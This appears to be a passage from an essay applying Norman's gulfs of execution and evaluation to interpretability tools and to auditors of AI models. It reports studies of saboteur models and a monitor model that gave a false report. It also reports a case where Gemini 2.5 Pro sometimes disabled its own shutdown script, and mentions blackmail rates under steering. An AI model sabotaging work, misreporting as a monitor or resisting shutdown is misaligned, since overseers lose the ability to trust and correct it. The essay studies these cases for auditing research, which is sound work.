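The two tasks can be hard to separate. In the test by Treutlein and colleagues, the human auditor had a definite suspicion to check, that some of the five models were saboteurs, and sorted them correctly within the two hours allowed. The auditing agent alone had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged sabotage correctly. For two of the models, however, this evidence did not show up in the overall report or the average scores. The human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring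 transcripts. One especially useful score was for bizarre behaviour of any kind.

A defender of Norman could cite that score as support. "What is strange here?" is a vague question, but a list sorted by strangeness answers it in the auditor's own terms. Perhaps auditors in open-ended investigations do form questions, and designers have neglected the vague ones.

But the auditor also had to learn how much strangeness was normal for these models. The two harmless ones behaved worse than ordinary Claude models, and one, while acting as a monitor, gave a plainly false report. The auditor looked for other clear cases of sabotage, couldn't establish any, and put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%. This is close to Kirsh's point about standards. A score can put the strangest transcripts first, but the auditor has to read many transcripts before knowing what a strange one from a harmless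 model looks like.

### Norman on alarms and diagnosis

In his 1986 chapter, Norman recognizes that people don't always begin with a goal. He describes an operator who monitors a complex process and reacts to events. When an indicator drifts out of range or an alarm sounds, the operator has to work out what has happened, and forms goals and intentions from that diagnosis. The operator then has to evaluate both the diagnosis and the actions that followed from it. Norman also notes that evaluating an outcome often leads to new goals, and that visible options help people form intentions by reminding them of what is possible.

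This answers part of Kirsh's criticism. Kirsh presents the cycle as a sequence that starts from a goal, but Norman explicitly allows people to start elsewhere. Kirsh's discovery of the sharpening filter could be an example of someone forming an intention because they saw the available options.

But the operator has an easier task than an auditor doing an open-ended investigation. The control room's designers decided which quantities matter and what range is safe, so an alarm already reflects their judgement that something is wrong. Feature dashboards have no safe range. The feature for AI governance would be active in any conversation about regulation, whether or not the model was biased, so an auditor who sees it has to decide whether there is anything to diagnose.

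Norman also names the hard step without explaining it. When his letter-writer wants to improve the letter's appearance, he says that getting from that goal to changing the paragraphs takes some problem solving. He treats diagnosis the same way in the control-room example. Norman has an answer about the order of the stages, but he largely concedes the point about where a new goal comes from. That omission is reasonable in a theory he called approximate, but it means that his gulfs can't explain why an auditor failed to think of a question.

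### Three additional gulfs

More recent researchers have tried to repair this omission by adding gulfs, and language models gave them a practical reason to. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue that most earlier research took the user's intention as given. When someone clicks the button for bold type, the designer rarely needs to know why. A chatbot has few buttons, and nearly all the user's work goes into deciding what to ask for.

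Their example is a toast. "Write a toast for Taylor" is easy to type and will probably produce something generic. A better prompt specifies that Taylor is the user's best friend and is retiring, that the toast should last about five minutes, and that it should contain a joke and a mention of golf. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between the initial intention and a prompt like this. It has three parts:

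- The capability gap is not knowing how to frame the task so that the model can do it.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request.
- The intentionality gap is not having a clear enough idea of the result to judge what comes back.

An auditor with an activation oracle that accepts free-form questions would face all three. "Is the model hiding anything?" is the equivalent of the first toast prompt. Suppose the oracle replies that the model is thinking about the user's nationality. The auditor understands the sentence but can't tell whether it's suspicious without some idea of what a hidden loyalty would look like. Subramonyam and colleagues distinguish this intentionality gap from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which comes from ambiguous feedback and can be narrowed by a better display. A clearer reply doesn't narrow the intentionality gap, because it comes from the user's unformed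 intentions.

They also warn that people fixate on the first output they see, and suggest that people with vaguer intentions may do so more. Anthropic's investigator similarly tended to stick to its early hypotheses. As one remedy, they propose an interface that asks for missing details, such as the intended audience. The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that making prompts easier to write won't be enough, and that models must also understand their users better. The second remedy carries a risk for auditors, because a tool that guesses what they want to know may narrow the audit to its guesses, much as Petri's summaries led agents to test for self-preservation.

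The gulf of goal formation comes from research on interactive charts and maps. *A Multiliteracy Model for Interactive Visualization Literacy* acknowledges that forming a goal was already a stage in Norman's cycle before Lam treated it as a gulf. The paper adds three levels. An analyst has to choose an overall line of inquiry, break it into tasks, and work out which of the tool's functions will help. An auditor might be good at the third, knowing every control on a dashboard, but have no line of inquiry.

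The researchers watched nine people use two interactive visualisations. One participant quickly found the right chart in a World Bank atlas, understood its axes and used its controls skilfully, but couldn't connect it with the question she was supposed to answer. The researchers class this as trouble with goal formation. But they had given her the question, so in Norman's terms it could equally be trouble with evaluation. They suspect the study revealed little about the highest level because they set the tasks. Most experiments on reading attribution maps share this limitation, because their researchers also told participants what to judge.

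Min and colleagues propose a gulf of abstraction, which concerns the level of detail. They move two of Norman's stages, forming the intention and evaluating the result, from the original gulfs into the new one. They also redescribe envisioning as the difficulty of matching a language model whose level of abstraction keeps changing.

This gulf helps explain what went wrong with the automated reports on the saboteurs. An average over thousands of transcripts was an overshoot, too high a level for someone looking for a few incriminating ones. The opposite mistake would be to hand the auditor all 2,100 transcripts. Min and colleagues describe a middle course, in which the system highlights phrases that recur across many texts. Because this leaves the reader to work out what the phrases mean, it might suit an open-ended investigation. But an auditor with no question also has no preferred level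 of detail, so a designer can't always use this gulf to decide whether to show more detail or less.

### Sorting one set of difficulties by gulf

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* shows how the gulfs can be used to categorize difficulties. In the study, eight people used an agent to calculate restocking orders for a food warehouse. The agent paused after each step so that they could check or correct its work. The researchers grouped the participants' difficulties as follows.

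| Difficulty | Gulf | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't question the agent's choices | Evaluation | 3 wanted to ask follow-up questions |
| Couldn't see the logic behind the values | Evaluation | 4 |
| Hesitated to make changes, because the effects on later steps were unclear | Execution | 5 |
| Struggled to specify the task at the start | Envisioning | 3 |
| Didn't know what to question or what else to try | Envisioning | All 8 wanted a "second pair of eyes" |

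The last difficulty was the most widespread, and Norman's two gulfs describe it least well. The participants affected had a task and could read the agent's steps in plain language, but they didn't know which steps to be suspicious of. One participant wanted help with "unknown unknowns".

The researchers then built a new version with features for each gulf. It showed the formulas, suggested questions and edits, and let users try an alternative from any step without losing the original. Sixteen people used both this version and a basic one that made all its changes at once and summarised them.

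Users of the new version explained the agent's work in more depth and wrote shorter prompts, averaging 13 words compared with 28. They also noticed slightly more problems per session, 2.12 compared with 1.75, though that count includes problems the tool pointed out. But they completed almost the same share of the task, 53% compared with 50%. This is mixed evidence for premise 5, because narrowing several gulfs at once improved people's understanding but hardly changed their success. One participant also felt less need to be thorough because the new version seemed more trustworthy, which would be worrying in an audit.

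Fifteen of the 16 people used the branches, while at most about half used the suggested questions. The researchers had added branching mainly to narrow the gulf of execution by making people less afraid of editing. It also lets users try something, look at the result and go back, as Kirsh did with the filters. Branching, the feature people used most, may have helped them discover what they wanted to do as well as do it.

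### What a new gulf has to predict

Adding gulfs has some value if each one leads to a different remedy. Envisioning meets this standard best, because it predicts that better feedback won't help a user whose intentions are vague, but that questions from the system might. The gulf of abstraction also predicts whether more or less detail will help, at least for a user with a definite need. Goal formation is less useful by itself because it gives a prominent name to a stage that Norman already had, though it is a reminder to researchers that success on set tasks may not carry over to open-ended work.

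The unclear boundaries between the gulfs are a weakness. The participant with the atlas could fit under goal formation or evaluation. In the spreadsheet study, reluctance to explore alternatives counts as an execution problem, while not knowing which alternatives to explore counts as an envisioning problem. Min and colleagues can treat envisioning as a case of abstraction. If researchers can file the same difficulty under several gulfs, they can't infer its cause from the label they choose.

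If every failure to use a tool gets its own gulf, the hypothesis about auditors also becomes impossible to test, because no experiment could show that gulfs are not the explanation. For example, saying that an auditor who never thought to ask about Russia fell into a "gulf of goal formation" only restates that the auditor didn't think of it. Premise 3 is useful because it can be false, as it often is in open-ended audits.

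Researchers could use AuditBench to measure how much that failure matters. They could give half the agents a list of the 14 possible behaviours, then test a raw and a redesigned display in each group. They would have to allow one guess instead of ten, since ten guesses from the list would include the right answer 71% of the time by luck. If the redesigned display helped only the agents with the list, the gulfs would matter mainly once an auditor has a question. If the list helped far more than the redesign, the lack of a question would explain many of the unused outputs better than the tool's language would.

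## Expert users

An agent in such an experiment would start every run as a beginner, but people improve with practice. Someone who reads sparse autoencoder (SAE) features every day for a year will get much quicker at it. If the gulfs were the main reason people leave interpretability tools unused, the most experienced researchers should use them most. But the Google DeepMind team that compared SAEs with linear probes spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then turned mainly to other research.

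### How practice affects the gulfs

Norman thinks expert users might cross both gulfs without any mental effort. He contrasts them with a novice sailor trying to hold a compass course. The boat may turn the opposite way from what the novice expects, and the compass is just as confusing. Experienced sailors object that this description makes a simple task sound hard, and Norman agrees that it is simple for anyone with the right idea of how the boat responds. He compares that idea to the scaffolding for a bridge. It is probably needed only for learning and for finding out what has gone wrong, so experts can usually do without it.

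Most of an auditor's job is finding out what has gone wrong. A researcher may read feature labels fluently without thinking about how an SAE works, but has to think about it again when a feature stays inactive on a text that should activate it. Norman's exemption for experts therefore covers only the easier, routine part of an audit.

Hutchins and colleagues hold that practice doesn't narrow a gulf. They quote an expert user of vi, a text editor that takes typed letters as commands. To delete a word, this user only had to think of deleting it, and their fingers typed "dw". The user asked how anything could be more direct. But "dw" is as far from the user's meaning as it was on the first day. The user now remembers the command instead of working it out, and credits the editor with the ease that came from their own practice.

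This makes experts unreliable judges of how hard a tool is to use. A researcher who calls a dashboard easy to read may find it easy because of years of practice, and one who has stopped using a tool may not remember how much effort it took.

Practice also teaches people what a tool is worth. Suppose an auditor opens a dashboard only when

$$\hat{v} > c$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the time they expect it to save and $c$ is the time it takes to read, both in minutes. A newcomer expects to save 60 minutes but needs 90 to make sense of the page, so they leave it closed. A year later they need only 10 minutes, but they have learned that the page usually saves them 5, so they still leave it closed. A gulf explains only the newcomer's decision. If gulfs are the main obstacle, use should rise with experience. If the evidence is weak, use should fall as people find that out.

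Hutchins and colleagues describe three changes in experienced users, and each leads to a different prediction about someone fluent in SAE features.

| Change in the user | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The skill becomes automatic | They read familiar features quickly, but a tool that needs less translation would still help them. |
| They adopt the system's terms | They keep using features and stop asking questions that features can't express. |
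| They become a virtuoso | They use features in ways the designers never planned, and take on tasks for which the tool is less suitable. |

The theory therefore allows for experts who give up a tool. Hutchins and colleagues mention graphical programs that people like at once but find clumsy as they gain experience, because the programs demand too many small actions and decisions.

### What practitioners said in 2020

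Before anyone audited language models with SAEs, Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). The interviewees built or worked with machine learning models in fields such as banking and healthcare. Many had tried SHAP or LIME, another method that scores the inputs to a single prediction, but they were generally uneasy about both. A principal data scientist in finance had found LIME "highly volatile", with results that varied widely depending on the random seed. The scientist found SHAP consistent, but still regarded its scores as estimates and wouldn't say that consistency was good enough.

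The data scientist had run LIME often enough to see its explanations change, so in this case experience gave a good reason to use the tool less. A beginner who ran it once would have seen one clear explanation and no sign that it could change.

Another interviewee described a problem much closer to Norman's. She built models for hospitals and had learned that doctors had little use for a ranking of 200 features, or even for the top ten. They always looked at the same five things and wanted information they could act on. Their medical expertise didn't help them turn a ranking into a treatment. Her team had to work out with them which features to show.

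The interviewees' work had also outgrown the tools. Many said they had to compare each new version of a model with others, as well as understand it on its own, and the tools gave them almost no help with comparison. Hutchins and colleagues' example of the piano and violin shows how this can happen, since players who improve begin to care about subtleties of sound that are easier to control on a violin. Similarly, an explanation of one prediction may answer a beginner's question but be of little use for the questions a professional asks.

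Hong and colleagues recruited interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, and looked for people who had already dealt with interpretability problems. That may be why this group was so wary, whereas the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues watched at work mostly trusted the plots too much. People may also be more critical of a tool in an interview than when they are looking at its results.

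### Why researchers keep or drop a tool

The Google DeepMind team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. The team wrote that it was disappointed with the progress of attempts, including its own, to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and using complicated ones only when those fail.

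For example, in one of its investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a command line when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers knew how to study a model's internals, but this takes a lot of resources with a model of that size, so they began by reading its reasoning. Gemini seemed confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it complied every time, and they ended the investigation without studying its internals.

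These researchers passed over white-box tools because they had a less demanding method and a way to check its answer, not because either gulf stopped them. This isn't the kind of non-use that matters for the argument about auditors, since there is no sign that the tools would have changed the verdict. The researchers' method does depend on the model's written reasoning reflecting what drives the model. In the discussion of Smith and colleagues' report, one commenter agreed that black-box methods can answer many such questions today but warned that this might not last.

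The team did not abandon SAEs altogether. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda calls them "pretty great" for finding explanations that a researcher hadn't expected. He says they do worse than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues draw the same distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones, and argue that it reconciles the good and bad results for SAEs.

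Experts recommend probes over SAEs for users with a definite question. This is awkward for the gulf account, which applies best to those users. A defender of Norman could reply that semantic distance explains the recommendation. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher supplies examples of harmful and harmless ones, so the probe starts from the researcher's own concept. With an SAE, the researcher has to search a ready-made dictionary of features for one close enough to that concept. This is a good reply, but it can't fully explain the recommendation, because probes also outperformed SAEs in tests where software did the classifying and nobody had to read a feature.

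Marks disagrees with the DeepMind team about where the value of interpretability lies, and attributes only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He thinks more of it lies in problems that people can name but can't isolate with data. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes, and in most conversations these are the same. An auditor who wants to tell them apart has a clear question but no examples to train a probe on. If Marks is right, experts who drop SAEs whenever they have a definite question may be giving them up too soon.

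Other researchers leave the tools unused for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga defends SAEs but reports getting no help from them in research that used networks small enough to analyse by hand. According to the same post, a group led by Lee Sharkey gave up on SAEs because of theoretical doubts about how models represent concepts. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes working towards better SAEs as reasonable, as long as nobody confuses hope for better ones with a belief that the current ones are great.

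The best evidence that practice does not close a gulf is that Anthropic's researchers built a tool to describe activations in sentences. Few organisations have had more practice at interpreting SAEs and attribution graphs, yet Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that these methods produce "complex objects that trained researchers need to carefully interpret". The experts in Kim and colleagues' study also needed most of a minute to judge the labels of a single feature.

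On a benchmark in which agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with the natural language autoencoder did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the model's training data. The gulf account would predict this, although the autoencoder may have given the agents better information as well as more readable information. *Would this change your answer?* later found no benefit from the same kind of tool on a narrower task.

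### Learning to think in features

Hutchins and colleagues saw a risk that users who adopt a system's terms may never think to ask some questions. Nanda's description of early 2024 resembles this. His team measured how well an SAE reconstructed a model's activations and worked on improving that number. He now thinks he learned little in those six months. The team made progress when it stopped asking whether it was close to a complete decomposition of the model and started asking what anyone could do with the technique.

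The team had become very good at answering a question that came from the tool. The tool's terms made that question very convenient because its answer was a number, but they didn't prevent the team from eventually asking a better one.

The DeepMind team now guards against this with a rule that researchers should not state the test of an apparent finding purely in interpretability terms. For example, showing that a model blackmails people more often when steered with a vector built from prompts about testing is stronger evidence than finding a feature whose dashboard suggests awareness of being tested. An auditor could apply the same rule by asking what each feature implies about the model's behaviour before putting it in a report.

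Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* argues that SAEs, which break a model's activity into many separate directions, miss the larger geometric structures that those directions form together. A researcher who looks through an SAE's features one at a time would have no particular reason to ask about these structures.

Some experts leave mechanistic interpretability rather than change their questions. Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, wanted to know about a model's goals and beliefs, while much of the field studied lower-level matters, such as how a model stores a particular fact. Experts like Tan can understand this work and still face semantic distance, because it is too far from the questions that matter to them.

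Hutchins and colleagues say that if users are expected to adopt a system's terms, the system should offer them a coherent way of thinking about the task. Interpretability may not offer one yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* observes that researchers use even basic words such as "concept" and "feature" inconsistently.

Sometimes an auditor does need to learn new terms. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' report imagines a general with foreign recruits who fight by a slightly different idea of honour from the general's own. To predict what they will do, the general has to learn their idea. Similarly, a model's nearest equivalent to "harmful" may not quite match the auditor's, and an auditor who insists on their own concept could predict the model badly. But an SAE's features may match neither the auditor's concepts nor the model's, so an auditor who learns to think in them may understand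 the model no better.

People can't report a question they haven't thought of, so there is little direct evidence about intentions that never arise. Nanda could give his account because he later changed his mind. To find other cases, researchers could give the same model to people trained on SAEs and to people who have only used chat, and compare the questions each group asks in the first hour.

### Using tools for other purposes

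Hutchins and colleagues describe virtuosos as people who "misuse" a limited tool to do what its designer never anticipated. Interpretability has several examples. One concerns the error that feature dashboards leave out. With the error included, the SAE equation is exact:

$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the features don't capture. According to agarriga, SAEs still account for only about 80% of the variation in a model's activations. Marks's work showed how to use this error, the tool's main defect, to judge when to trust the features. The researcher treats $\varepsilon$ as one more component when tracing how a model reached an answer. If $\varepsilon$ matters a great deal, the features are missing something relevant to that answer, and if it hardly matters, the researcher can rely on them more.

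Marks also used features to stop a classifier of short biographies from relying on gender, without data labelled by gender. This was a new task for SAEs, though he accepts that it proved easier than he had thought, since deleting words also works well. Neuronpedia's developers fed SAE features into natural language autoencoders "to see what would happen", and now offer this as a way to explain features. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees, a consultant, had learned to pay less attention to the top of a feature ranking, because the most important inputs are usually obvious and clients were more likely to learn something new from the fifth and sixth.

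A study of tool use could easily miss people like these. The consultant would seem to be ignoring the tool's main result, and a researcher who runs features through a program without opening a dashboard would count as a non-user in a log of page views. Anyone studying expert users would have to ask what those users were trying to do before deciding that they had left an output unused.

### Three kinds of expertise

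"Expert" can mean at least three things in an audit. An expert in the tool knows, among other things, which layer to read and which labels to distrust. An expert in the target model knows how that model normally behaves. The human auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' test had to learn this before deciding that the two harmless models were merely odd. An expert in audit judgement can say what would count as a serious fault and how much evidence a verdict needs.

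Hong and colleagues found in interviews that companies divide the relevant knowledge among different people. Model builders know the tools and the model. "Model breakers", who check whether the model does what it should, include product managers, legal auditors and specialists such as physicians, and they may know little about machine learning. A physician who worked on a model that predicts deaths wanted above all to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as an error that leaves a critically ill patient without treatment. Recognising such an error takes medical knowledge, which a builder may lack. Builders complained of a "curse of knowledge", because they couldn't tell what their colleagues didn't know.

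The table gives some likely combinations.

| Person | Tool | Target model | Judgement | Likely trouble with a feature dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE engineer new to auditing | High | Low | Low | Reads the labels easily but can't tell which ones matter |
| Tester who has chatted with the model for months | Low | High | Medium | Knows what is unusual but can't find the feature for it |
| Compliance officer | Low | Low | High | Knows what evidence is needed but can't tell whether the page provides it |

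The tester's trouble comes from the gulf of execution, and a better search box might solve it. The engineer can cross most of both gulfs but gets stuck at the last stage, comparing the display with the goal. More practice with SAEs wouldn't help the engineer much, because the engineer needs to know more about models and audits. Someone who watched the engineer read a relevant label and do nothing might blame the dashboard, but the engineer needs a colleague who knows the model.

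People can have good judgement about a tool's output before they have any skill with the tool. Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens. One student still couldn't see how to draw a firm conclusion about a model's general behaviour from the lens's output. A specialist would have the same doubt, since a few readings from the lens can't establish a general trend. Some of the others said they trusted the lens because of their dealings with the people running the workshop, not because of anything in its output.

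DeepMind's list of what interpretability researchers do well also combines tool skills with judgement. It includes working with a model's internals, which is a tool skill, and forming competing hypotheses and trying to disprove them, which the team admits is "hardly unique to interpretability". This helps explain how the team could stop relying on SAEs and still consider itself well suited to investigating models. In the shutdown case, it mostly used judgement.

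### Sensemaking, distributed cognition and situated action

Researchers who study skilled work have alternatives to Norman's account, one of which is sensemaking. In sensemaking, people gradually build an explanation that fits scattered evidence, and the question often changes along with the answer. Hong and colleagues' interviewees talked about interpretability in much this way. One wanted to question a model as if in an interview, and others described returning repeatedly to the same issues after a model was in use.

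According to Google DeepMind, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic picks an interesting question and tries features, probes and steering until the researchers understand what is going on. One project began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a definite goal. The researchers devised tests only after they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the assistant's character. They could then test, for example, whether strengthening that direction makes the model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey finds such tests useful at the end of a project but not particularly helpful along the way.

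Sensemaking explains why an expert might set an output aside and return to it weeks later, when a new idea has made it relevant. The gulfs don't explain this, because neither the display nor the tool has changed. If experts work this way, non-use also depends on when someone measures it. DeepMind advises most researchers to set a time limit on exploration in advance. Its own target is about two weeks, and a limit that short might have ended the work on the assistant's character early. In Norman's defense, he allowed for people who form goals from what they observe, and Lindsey's team still had to cross both gulfs each time it tried something. But the team's success depended on choosing which odd result to pursue. DeepMind calls this "research taste", and Norman's theory doesn't account for it, much as Kirsh complained.

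Distributed cognition treats thinking as something people do together, using instruments and documents. Hutchins, who helped introduce the gulfs, later became one of the best-known proponents of this view. It implies that an expert who never opens a dashboard may be working normally if a colleague reads it and passes on what matters. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees gave plots to his company's auditors and lawyers to help them explain his models to their superiors. Over time they came to trust his work, and he gained more freedom in choosing models. A few interviewees implied that including an explanation could reassure people simply because it showed diligence. In that case an output affects a decision even if nobody understands it, which the gulfs can't explain.

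Norman's account partly extends to teams. Each time one person hands a plot to another, the second person has to interpret it, so a team has more gulfs to cross than a single user. The curse of knowledge also closely resembles Norman's warning that users never see the designer's model of a system. But his account starts from one user's goal, and the data scientist, the lawyer and the sales representative who wants the loan approved all have different goals. Anyone measuring a gulf would first have to decide whose goal to measure it from.

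Situated action, the view associated with Suchman, puts more weight on circumstances. DeepMind advises starting with the simplest method, but similarly notes that what counts as simple depends on the situation. A team that can already generate attribution graphs easily should use them routinely, while an equally skilled team that can't might reasonably never make one. This explains how equally expert people can treat the same tool so differently. A defender of Norman's account could count setting up a tool as part of the gulf of execution, but that stretches the idea considerably, since a team with no trained SAE for its model has no controls to operate.

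An expert's decision whether to show an explanation at all can also depend on who will read it. A physician in Hong and colleagues' study had hesitated to give hospital staff explanations of a model's predictions, because the staff might mistake a listed symptom for a cause. He changed his mind after learning more about the staff, who already knew that correcting a patient's heart rate doesn't cure the disease behind it. This fits Norman's advice that designers begin with what their users know.
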